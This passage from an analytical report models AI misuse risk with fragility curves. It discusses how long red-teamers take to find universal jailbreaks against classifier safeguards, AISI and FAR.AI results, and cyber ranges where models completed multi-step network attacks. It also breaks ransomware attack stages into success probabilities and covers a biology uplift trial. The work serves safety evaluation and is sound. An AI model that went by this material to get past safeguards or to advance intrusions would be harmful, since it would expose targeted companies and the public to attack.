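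*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses the same idea to measure how well AI agents resist illicit requests, counting strategies tried instead of hours. It borrows two functions from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last. The survival function is the chance that no strategy has worked so far, and the discovery function is the chance that at least one has. Plotted against effort, the discovery function is essentially a fragility curve.

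Jailbreak success depends heavily on the attacker's skill. Timm and colleagues combined publicly known techniques at random into 1,000 candidate jailbreaks, and one experienced tester put together another 500 by hand. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal, about 12 times the 6.3% rate for the random ones. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the expert's rate was 46.2%, about 26 times the random rate of 1.8%. A single curve fitted to both sets of results would not represent either kind of attacker.

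Clymer and colleagues focus on novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. They recommend testers who are on average more competent than those novices and at least as well resourced, which makes the curve deliberately cautious. It would understate the risk from a government's hackers.

Testing effort is hard to measure. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which studied an earlier version of Anthropic's defence, researchers estimated total testing time from access logs. They divided the logs into blocks of time, counted the active blocks, and chose the block length whose total best matched the hours testers reported in a survey. They warn that testers may have overstated their hours, which would shift the whole curve to the right and make the safeguard look stronger than it is.

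### Collecting the results

The procedure in Clymer and colleagues' safety case is the closest published precedent for this step. Experts write a set of requests that represents the path to harm. Each member of a red team, a group paid to attack the safeguards, then tries to get those requests answered. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). This gives one curve per tester, relating time spent to requests answered. The developer then combines the curves and extrapolates them.

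The developer tests account bans separately, because a tester who keeps losing accounts spends less time looking for weaknesses, and the results become erratic. In the main test, testers keep their accounts but learn when they would have been banned. For each ban, the developer adds the estimated time needed to get a new account to the tester's total. A second team measures how long that takes.

For a sound fit, testers should work separately, because if one shares a method with the others, six results amount to one independent result. The analyst should also record the date and version of the safeguard. Unlike a tank on a shake table, a classifier may change halfway through a month of tests, whether or not the change is a patch for a reported weakness. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that models' refusal scores change from one day to the next,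 which SecureBio takes as evidence that developers are modifying safeguards.

### Fitting a curve when some tests find nothing

Suppose six testers each get up to 40 hours to break the hypothetical classifier. Four succeed, after 5, 12, 20 and 30 hours. The other two run out of time. Statisticians call those two results censored, because they show only that the break time is more than 40 hours.

The curve has the same lognormal form as the tank's, with hours in place of g:

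F(t) = Φ( ln(t / Tm) / beta R )

Tm is the median time to break, and beta R is the spread between attackers. To find the values that make the six results most likely, the analyst multiplies one factor for each test. A tester who succeeded at time t contributes f(t), the slope of the curve at that time. A tester who ran out of time contributes 1 − F(40), the chance of lasting longer than 40 hours:

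likelihood = f(5) × f(12) × f(20) × f(30) × [1 − F(40)]²

The maximum is at a median of about 25 hours and a beta R of about 1.03. Leaving out the two unsuccessful tests gives a median of 14 hours, which is too low because it ignores the evidence that the classifier sometimes holds. Treating them as breaks at exactly 40 hours gives 20 hours, which is also too low.

If no tester succeeds, the likelihood keeps rising as Tm grows, so no best estimate exists. The tests give only a lower bound, as shake-table tests do when no specimen fails. If p is the chance that a tester breaks the classifier within 40 hours, all six testers fail with probability (1 − p)⁶. This falls to 5% at p = 0.39, so six failed attempts give 95% confidence only that p is below 39%. Converting this to a bound on the median requires assuming a beta. With a beta of 1.03, the lower bound on the median is about 53 hours, not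 much longer than the tests.

FAR.AI faced this problem with two of its four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search at $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Testers found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI gives a lower bound of about $14,000. That bound depends on how much testing FAR.AI did, so it should not go into a fit as a measured break cost.

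Such a bound also covers only the kinds of attack tested. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, the success rate of candidates drawn from the same pool is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. But FAR.AI deliberately left out categories of more powerful and expensive attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had announced in February 2026 an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

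### Separating randomness from lack of knowledge

The invented beta R of 1.03 is large. The testers' times differ because of skill and luck, and the developer cannot know which attacker will turn up, so more testing will not remove this spread. Real differences between people may be larger. In Gray Swan's figures for 26 models in its public testing, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, an average of about 1,260 each. Of those messages, 2.8% produced a break, but only 1,179 people got one or more. If everyone had sent 1,260 messages with the same 2.8% chance each time, almost everyone would have succeeded. Many probably gave up early, and skill must account for some of the rest.

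The first source of beta U is the small number of tests. For the six results above, the standard error of the logarithm of the median is about 0.45, so the analyst has 90% confidence that the true median lies between 12 and 52 hours. At 10 hours of effort, the middle curve gives a 19% chance of failure, while the curves with medians of 12 and 52 hours give 44% and 6%. This band is still too narrow, because the usual formula underestimates the standard error with so few results.

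Testers also differ from real attackers. They may be more skilled, but they may not buy stolen methods or collaborate for months, and their results cannot include a method that nobody has thought of yet. The analyst has to set this part of beta U by judgement. If it is 0.5, the total beta U is √(0.45² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.67. The chance of failure at 10 hours then ranges from 3% to 58%, and the HCLPF is about 90 minutes, meaning the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than one in twenty such attackers would break the classifier within that time.

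Hiring 24 testers instead of six would halve the part of beta U that comes from sample size, but total beta U would fall only from 0.67 to 0.55. Beyond 24 testers, the money is probably better spent on testers who more closely resemble the attackers.

The curve describes how long it takes to discover a universal jailbreak, but once one is published online, anyone who finds it can use it in minutes. Publication is uncertain and would move the curve far to the left for every attacker at once, so the analyst should treat it as a separate event.

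### The AI Security Institute's evidence

AISI has some of the best public data on how long safeguards last. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI's experts attacked systems from leading AI companies. They looked for universal jailbreaks that produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, and found one in every system they tested.

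The same report compares two unnamed models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert broke the older model in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. Breaking the newer one took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. AISI's experts expect that a novice would need far longer. The testers measured whether the models complied, which AISI cautions may not indicate risk, because the information could be inaccurate or a novice might be unable to use it.

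The comparison uses one test of each model. If experts' times vary as much as those of the invented testers, the true ratio of the two medians could be from about 4 to more than 400. The improvement is very likely real, but the two models do not represent all frontier models. As of late November 2026, AISI's list of red-team posts included no newer comparison measured in hours.

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, gives further comparisons of time to break, which Davies calls a rough metric. One model took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests, a roughly thirtyfold gap. Recent models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and 5 hours, a roughly tenfold range.

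AISI also checked whether more capable models resist attacks better. It took attacks collected in a public competition run with Gray Swan, measured how often they succeeded against each model, and plotted the results against the models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The R² was 0.097, so GPQA scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Davies described a slight tendency for more capable models to be more robust. He and the report attribute the large gains to what companies invested in their defences.

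GPQA is a poor choice of axis, and Davies called it flawed, so a better measure might show a somewhat stronger trend. The competition also covered many kinds of malicious requests, not just biological misuse, where companies have concentrated their defences. Still, a trend this weak could hardly explain a 40-fold change in six months.

FAR.AI's 2026 tests support the same conclusion. The cost of breaking the four flagship models varied more than a hundredfold. Grok 4.5 was no safer overall than its predecessor, Grok 4.3. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but found as many or more in Grok 4.5 for each of the other four domains. Random search also found more in total in Grok 4.5. Timm and colleagues note that the most robust safeguards appear to result from more than a year of work on several layers of defence.

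### A surface over capability and effort

A plot of safeguard failure against the capability of released models would therefore probably be nearly flat, with a lot of scatter. That would not show that capability has no effect. Engineers design nuclear plants on shakier sites to withstand stronger earthquakes, so a plot of failure rates across plants against local shaking could also be nearly flat, even though each pump would be more likely to fail when the ground shook harder.

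To find the effect of capability, the analyst has to hold the safeguard fixed. Greater capability could make the safeguard fail more or less often, though the invented classifier failed more often when it guarded the more capable models. AISI raises the possibility that capable systems become easier to attack if their defences do not keep up.

A surface can represent both capability and effort:

F(c, t) = Φ( [ln(t / T0) + g ln(c / c0)] / beta R )

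Here t is the attacker's effort in hours and c is the capability of the protected model, measured as its cyber time horizon. T0 is the median time to break the safeguard when it protects a model of reference capability c0. The constant g is the rate at which the safeguard weakens as the protected model's capability rises. If g is zero, the surface is flat along the capability axis, and if g is negative, safeguards on more capable models are harder to break.

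The invented classifier has a T0 of 25 hours at a c0 of 2 hours. For simplicity, beta R is 1.0 and g is 0.3. With that g, a fourfold rise in the time horizon cuts the median time to break by about a third. The last column adds an upgraded classifier that takes ten times as long to break.

| Attacker's effort | 2-hour model | 8-hour model | 32-hour model | 32-hour model, upgraded classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
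| 1 hour | 0.06% | 0.25% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| 10 hours | 18% | 31% | 47% | 0.8% |
| 40 hours | 68% | 81% | 90% | 16% |

Effort affects the failure rate much more than capability does here, and the upgrade more than offsets a sixteenfold rise in the time horizon. If the developer releases the upgrade together with the 32-hour model, outsiders who test each released model for 10 hours will see failure rates of 18%, 31% and 0.8%. They might conclude that greater capability makes models harder to misuse, and then badly underestimate the risk from the next model if it comes with no upgrade.

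Estimating g takes experiments that outsiders usually cannot run. The developer can put the same classifier in front of several of its models, test each combination with the same kind of attacker, and fit one surface to all the results, with a separate T0 for each version of the classifier. Testing four models with six testers each would take up to 960 hours of expert work. GovAI recommends that developers assess safeguards for each major deployment, because a company may offer the same model with different protections to different customers. Each of these deployments also needs its own T0.

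Attackers' own tools also shift the surface. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) found that when one model attacks another, the success rate drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. As attackers' models improve, the developer will therefore have to repeat some of the tests to find the new T0.

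## Drawing success curves for the steps toward a harm

An attacker who breaks a safeguard gains a model that will help, but must still complete the steps toward the harm, and each step needs its own success curve. The closest existing work is SaferAI's set of nine cyberattack models, published in December 2025.

### SaferAI's nine cyber risk models

Each of the nine models covers one type of attacker, one type of target and one method. Murray and colleagues grade attackers from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the best hacking units of leading states). In the OC1 scenario, amateurs trick company staff by email, and in the OC5 scenario, a state steals missile and aircraft designs from a defence contractor. The other scenarios include ransomware attacks on small and large companies and sabotage of critical infrastructure.

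The expected yearly damage in a scenario is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Only the chance of success breaks down into harm steps. For these the team used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as getting initial access or moving to other machines. They kept a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack. Since the attacker must succeed at every remaining step, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is a product:

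P(s) = P(s_1 | B) × P(s_2 | s_1, B) × … × P(s_n | s_(n−1), B)

Here s_i is success at step i, and B is the AI model's benchmark score, meaning the hardest benchmark task the model can solve. Each term is conditional on success at the previous step, and plotting it against B gives that step's success curve.

The team draws each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each quantity to those that depend on it. The benchmark score is the root node, where the arrows start, so changing it changes every step that depends on it. It plays the role of ground acceleration in a seismic study, although some steps can still depend on one another once the score is fixed. The team uses BountyBench scores for steps that involve exploiting software flaws and Cybench scores for the rest. They concede that neither benchmark fits well for moving through a network or negotiating a ransom.

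The models assume full access to the AI, so they contain no safeguard curve. Murray and colleagues suggest adding one as an extra factor, the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. They left it out because attackers could jailbreak even frontier models at the time. That reason is weaker now that FAR.AI's testers have failed to find universal jailbreaks for two leading models.

### How experts drew the curves

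The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts about one scenario, ransomware against small companies, and nine took part. For each factor and benchmark task, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. After making 50 of these estimates each, the experts discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), then estimated everything again on their own. To limit the work, the team did not ask about steps at which attackers already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI.

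The experts expected the curves for different steps to have different shapes. For initial access, they thought AI models able to solve only the easier tasks would hardly help. They expected the curve to jump and then flatten once models could solve the harder tasks, because those involve exploiting the kind of flaw that lets an intruder in. They drew a smoother rise for running malicious code on the victim's machines, and a curve that stayed flat and then rose sharply for encrypting the victim's files. They disagreed strongly about whether victims would pay, since an AI model that is good at hacking may be no better at negotiating.

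The experts' uncertainty ranges were less useful. An expert whose estimates are far from the group's average should usually give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured how well each expert's ranges followed this pattern and found correlations from 0.08 to 0.8, averaging 0.38. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the value without AI, and another gave the same answer for all five tasks.

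Surveying people about all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so for the other eight the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented specialists, including a malware analyst and a network defender. The model also answered the ransomware questions so that the team could compare its answers with the experts'. Its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities such as the number of attackers, its estimates were up to 70% lower.

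The human experts' estimates of total risk rose steadily with the difficulty of the hardest task solved, but the simulated experts' estimates sometimes fell. The estimates should not fall if an AI model that solves a harder task can also solve every easier one, as the team told the simulated experts to assume. Perhaps the simulated experts reacted to how relevant each task looked, or perhaps they judged difficulty better than the team did. The steady rise in the human estimates is also weak evidence, because the experts saw all five tasks together, which may have encouraged them to give rising numbers.

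With the best AI models of late 2025, expected damage was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for phishing by amateurs. It was lower for espionage by states and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would hinder these attackers. They also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages, so the decreases are partly an artefact.

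### One ransomware scenario as a set of curves

The ransomware attack on a small company illustrates how these estimates form curves. The table gives the most likely chance of success at each step. The team estimated the values for attackers without AI from industry reports and incident data. The simulated experts estimated the other two columns, one for attackers using the best AI of late 2025 and one for attackers using a hypothetical model that solves even the hardest benchmark tasks.

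| Step | Without AI | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get initial access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gain higher privileges | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Map the network | 85% | 81% | 81% |
| Move to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Collect data | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Control the machines remotely | 90% | 93% | 93% |
| Copy the data out | 85% | 91% | 91% |
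| Encrypt the victim's files | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Get the victim to pay | 30% | 34% | 30% |

Multiplying the first nine rows gives a chance of technical success of 6.4% without AI, 11% with the late-2025 AI and 14% with the most capable AI. These products are rough, because multiplying the most likely values of uncertain quantities does not give the most likely value of their product. The team's simulation, which samples from the whole range for each step, gives a most likely chance of success of 1.6% for the late-2025 AI and 4.4% for the most capable one. The 90% ranges, 0.4% to 15% and 1.3% to 18%, mostly overlap.

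Small changes in the table mean little. Nobody re-estimated the four steps at which attackers already succeed at least 85% of the time, yet their values shift by up to six percentage points between the first two columns, apparently because of how the team fitted its distributions. The five-point rise for moving to other machines could have the same cause. The clearest gain is the 17-point rise at initial access.

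Three points per step are too few to fit a curve. The benchmark ranks give only the order of the tasks, not the distance between, say, task 14 and task 47, so we cannot use them to work out how steep a curve is. The values also start far above zero, because criminals already succeed without AI. The fragility formula for the water tank cannot represent this, as it always runs from 0% to 100%.

### Steep, flat and capped curves

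Adding a floor and a ceiling to the tank's formula solves this problem:

S(c) = L + (U − L) × Φ( ln(c / c50) / beta )

S(c) is the chance of success at a step with an AI model of capability c. The floor L is the chance without AI, and the ceiling U is the chance with the most capable AI imaginable. At c50, the chance is halfway between L and U, and beta sets how gradually it rises with capability. When L is 0 and U is 1, S(c) is the same lognormal curve as before.

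The hypothetical developer might use it to analyse an attack by an inexperienced intruder whose AI model has its safeguards off. The intruder has to exploit a flaw in the company's website, move from there to the valuable machines, avoid detection and get the company to pay. The step of moving to the valuable machines keeps its earlier median of 8 hours and beta of 1.0.

| Step | Floor and ceiling | c50 and beta | 2-hour model | 8-hour model | 32-hour model |
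|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit the website (steep) | 5%, 95% | 8 h, 0.4 | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| Reach the valuable machines (gradual) | 0%, 100% | 8 h, 1.0 | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| Avoid detection (capped) | 10%, 50% | 4 h, 0.8 | 18% | 42% | 50% |
| Get paid (flat) | 25%, 35% | 8 h, 1.5 | 27% | 30% | 33% |

Once the AI is very capable, the ceilings matter more than the medians. The four ceilings multiply to 17%, so the whole attack succeeds no more than about 17% of the time, however good the AI becomes. With the 32-hour model, it already succeeds 14% of the time. The ceilings are hard to estimate because they describe AI that does not exist yet.

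*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports similar shapes. Average success on short hacking challenges rose from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks, but only from 51% to 52% in evading detection. The scores of 100% show that the challenges had become too easy. They are weak evidence of how high success can go on the real steps, because GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

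The ordinary lognormal curve gives an implausible forecast when fitted to the evasion results. If GPT-6 Astra's cyber horizon is four times GPT-5.6 Sol's, a curve through 51% and 52% has a beta of about 55, and the horizon would have to grow by a further factor of more than 10²⁹ for success to reach 90%. A beta above 3 or so is a sign that the step has a ceiling or that the axis measures the wrong ability.

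Averaging several experts' curves can hide a steep one. Suppose the experts agree that a step has a steep curve, with a beta of 0.4, but disagree about where the curve rises, with a spread of 0.9 on the logarithmic scale. The composite beta is √(0.4² + 0.9²) ≈ 0.98, almost the same as for the gradual step in the table. A gradual step gives the developer some warning, because each new AI model raises the success rate a little, but with a steep step, tests find almost nothing until one model suddenly succeeds. The developer should therefore keep the experts' individual curves as well as the average.

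### What the cyber ranges measured

Cyber ranges test whole attacks, so they offer a check on such estimates. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI model to complete it, in April 2026. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the first version of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was better, because chance would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time if the two versions were equally able.

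The results on AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, are much clearer. Its network has stronger security controls, and AISI did not plant a route for an attacker to find. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test and GPT-6.2 Astra passed all 12. GPT-6 Astra passed 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its last one.

Eleven successes out of 11 put GPT-6 Astra's true success rate above 76% with 95% confidence. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, its true rate is below 22%. On a lognormal curve, going from 22% to 76% requires log capability to rise by about 1.5 betas. If the newer model's cyber horizon is twice the older one's, beta is at most about 0.47, which makes the curve steep. If it is ten times as long, beta could be as high as 1.6. An analyst can therefore estimate the curve's steepness from the jump between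 generations only by knowing how far apart the two AI models are, and METR could not precisely determine even GPT-5.6 Sol's software horizon.

Some of the steepness comes from the length of the attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, all equally hard and independent. An AI that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the whole attack 3% of the time, and one that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes it 72% of the time. The curve for the whole attack can therefore rise steeply while the curve for each step is nearly flat. GPT-5.6 Sol's results fit this pattern, since it scored 94% on Irregular's short network challenges but never solved Zero Energy.

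The curve also depends on how difficult the target is. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completes The Last Ones, the weakly defended network. A harm step's curve therefore needs to state the target's defences, just as a safeguard's curve needs to state the attacker's time and skill. Recording the number of steps completed also helps, because it distinguishes between AI models that all fail to finish.

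The test conditions favoured the AI. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the simulation had no security team watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as a harm-step curve requires. The missing security team matters most, since evasion is the skill that barely improved in Irregular's tests. Success against a defended company is probably well below 100%, but the test gives no estimate of how far below.

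Even so, the results cast doubt on some of the simulated experts' reasoning. Their estimate for moving to other machines rose only from 65% to 71% because they assumed that no AI, however capable, could overcome network segmentation (dividing a network into separate zones). Yet two AI models got through the Zero Energy network without human help, even though it had gone through a security design review. The models may have had an easier time than a real intruder would, but a ceiling of about 71% now looks too low for networks without active defenders.

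### A trial in a biology laboratory

The best measurement for biology comes from a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with safety classifiers switched off. Success meant completing all three core tasks.

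Before the trial, the team assumed certain success rates to decide how many people to recruit. In a companion study, subject experts and superforecasters made their own predictions. Both expected AI to more than double the success rate.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
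| Measured | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

Four successes out of 77 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 1% to 13%, so the forecast of 27% was clearly too high. However, the trial could not rule out the forecasters' expectation that AI would more than double the rate. Both groups had so few successes that the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecasters' ratio of 2.25.

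Results for parts of the work suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. A model fitted after the trial, which pools all the tasks, estimates that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

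The trial gives the floor of a success curve and one point slightly to the right of it. For the whole sequence, the two are nearly equal. The curve could be flat, or mid-2025 AI could have been just short of a steep rise. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, and AI models have improved a great deal since then.

The obstacles the novices met may help predict the curve's shape. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video teaches manual skills better. If hands-on skill is the bottleneck, better text answers will not help much and the curve will level off at a low success rate. But the AI models also made frequent mistakes in choosing genetic sequences and materials, and newer models should make fewer. Also, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a photograph for it to examine, which is under-elicitation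 that practice would reduce. Repeating the trial with a current AI model would distinguish between these explanations better than asking more experts.

The forecasters in biology overestimated AI, while the simulated experts in cybersecurity may have underestimated it. One possible reason is that AI can carry out a network attack itself but needs a person to do laboratory work. The analyst therefore cannot correct elicited curves by moving them all in one direction. Until someone has tested a step, its beta U has to be large enough to cover errors in either direction.

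### Whether to ask about steps at all

An analyst could skip the steps, show experts everything known about a new AI model and ask how much damage it will do in a year. One argument for this approach is that experts can use richer information than a benchmark score, such as detailed accounts of what the AI did in tests. They can also allow for reactions that are left out when the analyst multiplies estimates for each step. If an attack becomes very profitable, many more criminals will try it. If losses grow, companies will improve their defences and governments may step in. Experts who agree on every narrow question may still disagree about the total because they disagree with how the analyst combined the answers, and the step-by-step calculation doesn't show this.

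SaferAI's researchers reply that the experts found narrow questions easier to reason about. With a broad question, each expert may imagine a different attack, so a spread in the answers could come from different interpretations instead of disagreement. The researchers also cite older studies in which breaking a question into parts improved the estimates. Modelling the steps separately lets them calculate which ones account for most of the risk, which helps defenders decide where to spend money. But they admit that they don't know whether the gain from narrow questions outweighs the errors made in combining the answers, and that their models ignore most of the reactions just described. They would like to use broad estimates to check the detailed ones.

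The case for asking about steps is strong for success curves, because testers can measure a step. A laboratory trial or a cyber range can show within weeks that an elicited curve is wrong, while a forecast of yearly damage can't be checked until the damage would have occurred. A numerical forecast can still be clearly wrong, though. As Murray and colleagues point out in their methodology paper, if a risk model predicts ten times the usual harm and none appears, reviewers will know to look for the error. The objection to asking about steps is stronger for the number of attacks, which depends on profit and on how defenders respond.

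The hypothetical developer has the resources to use both methods. Its four curves give the inexperienced intruder a 3% chance of completing the attack with the 8-hour model. It then asks a separate group of experts to estimate that chance directly, without showing them the curves. If they answer 15%, the developer should ask them which step they think an intruder could avoid. For example, an intruder who paid a criminal with existing access to the company's network could skip the website step, which would double the chance to about 6%.

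## Replacing the hazard curve

The hypothetical developer now has curves that give the chance of failure or success at any capability level. To calculate risk from them, it also needs to know how likely each level is. A seismic analyst gets this from the hazard curve, but AI has no direct counterpart to that curve.

Earthquakes recur at a rate that barely changes over a plant's lifetime. At the invented site, shaking exceeds 0.3 g once in 10,000 years on average and is over within minutes. By contrast, once a model with an 8-hour cyber horizon exists, attackers may still be able to use it a year later, and better models usually follow. A developer can restrict or withdraw its own model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

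An earthquake also strikes without anyone deciding that it should, whereas a model causes no misuse until somebody attempts it. In the seismic integral, the slope of the hazard curve supplies the "per year". A probability distribution over capability has no unit of time, so the yearly rate has to come from the attempts:

expected harms per year = N × P

N is the number of attempts in a year and P is the average chance that an attempt succeeds. An analyst can average P over the uncertainty about one model, over all the models attackers can reach, or over the future path of capability, depending on the decision at hand.

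### Uncertainty about one model

A developer deciding whether to release a model, and with which safeguards, needs to know how dangerous that particular model is. Its tests give only an estimate of the model's capability, so it averages over the values the true capability might have:

P = ∫ A(c) × S(c) × p(c) dc

Here p(c) is the probability density of the model's true capability, given the test results. A(c) is the chance that an attacker with a stated amount of time and skill gets past the safeguards, and S(c) is the chance that the attacker then causes the harm. Multiplying A(c) by S(c) assumes the two are independent at a given capability.

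For a single harm step with a lognormal curve, the analyst can skip the integral and combine the measurement error with beta, as before. Suppose tests put the developer's new model at 4 hours, again with an error of 0.6 on the log scale. This uncertainty raises the chance of success at the gradual step, reaching the valuable machines, only from 24% to 28%. It raises the chance at the steep website step from 9% to 20%, after allowing for that step's floor and ceiling, because the model may well already be on the steep part of the curve.

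This adjustment covers random error but not under-elicitation. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, for models at the frontier in mid-2026, raising the limit on tokens (the small chunks of text a model reads and writes) from 2.5 million to 50 million per task moved the 80% cyber horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. On the curve for reaching the valuable machines, that raises the chance of success from 8% to 71%. Real attackers could easily afford 50 million tokens. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens on Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85. The developer should therefore centre p(c) on the result at a large token budget, and treat even that as a lower bound if performance was still rising when the test stopped.

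A developer must also repeat the exercise whenever it updates a model.

Each year brings a new set of earthquakes, but a model's true capability is a single unknown value that affects every attempt. Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that attempts succeed 1% of the time or 20% of the time, and expects ten attempts. Treating each attempt as an independent draw at the average rate of 10.5% gives a 67% chance of at least one success. The correct figure is 49%, the average of 10% (if the lower rate is true) and 89% (if the higher one is). Both calculations give the same expected number of successes, but the developer should report the 10% and the 89% as well as their average, because the risk depends so heavily on which rate is true.

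### The models attackers can reach

Attackers are not limited to one developer's model. To find out how much a stronger safeguard would reduce total harm, the analyst has to average over all the models they might use:

P = Σ wᵢ × Aᵢ × S(cᵢ)

For each model i, wᵢ is the share of attempts that use it, Aᵢ is the chance that the attacker gets past its safeguards, and cᵢ is its capability. For an open-weight model, Aᵢ is close to 1, since anyone who has the weights can usually remove the safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can build working exploits by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu AI, but AISI also found that safeguards were barely an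 obstacle when it tested other open-weight models.

The top of this distribution depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the closed frontier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scores 160 on the cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index. That is between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April), which put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October 2026, when the closed frontier had reached 171. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests. In July, AISI put the lag on its own cyber tests at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

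Lags in general ability tend to be shorter than lags in cyber ability, which are the better guide for network intrusion. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a public closed model first reached an open-weight model's current score. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so a lag figure is of little use without its date.

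A lag in months also has to be converted to a distance on the capability axis. If the horizon doubles every d months, a lag of L months makes the open-weight model's horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(L/d). With a lag of 6.5 months and a doubling time of 4.7 months, the factor is 2.6. The same lag is a larger gap when the frontier moves faster.

Suppose 100 intruders a year have a foothold in a company's network and want to reach the valuable machines. Sixty use the hypothetical developer's 8-hour model and each spend ten hours attacking its classifier. This gives them a 31% chance of getting help, and those who get it have a 50% chance of success. The other 40 use an open-weight model with a 3.1-hour horizon, no working safeguards and a 17% chance of success. About 16 intruders succeed in total. If the developer installs the upgraded classifier, which takes ten times as long to break, and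 nobody changes tools, the total falls to 7. If the 60 switch to the open-weight model, the total is 17.

The upgrade would then have achieved nothing, despite excellent results in the developer's own tests. The shares wᵢ depend on the safeguards, so the analyst must re-estimate them for each option. A safeguard helps most while the guarded model is far ahead of anything attackers can get elsewhere. The lag also measures how long governments and companies that defend networks have to prepare.

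### A path over time

A developer planning how soon to strengthen its safeguards, or a government planning its defences, needs the risk over a period during which capability will rise:

harms between now and time T = ∫₀ᵀ N(t) × P(c(t)) dt

The path c(t) gives the capability at each date. The simplest path is steady doubling, c(t) = c₀ × 2^(t/d), where c₀ is today's capability and d is the doubling time.

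AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* shows how quickly estimates of d have changed. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, so the tasks could not show the limit of its ability.

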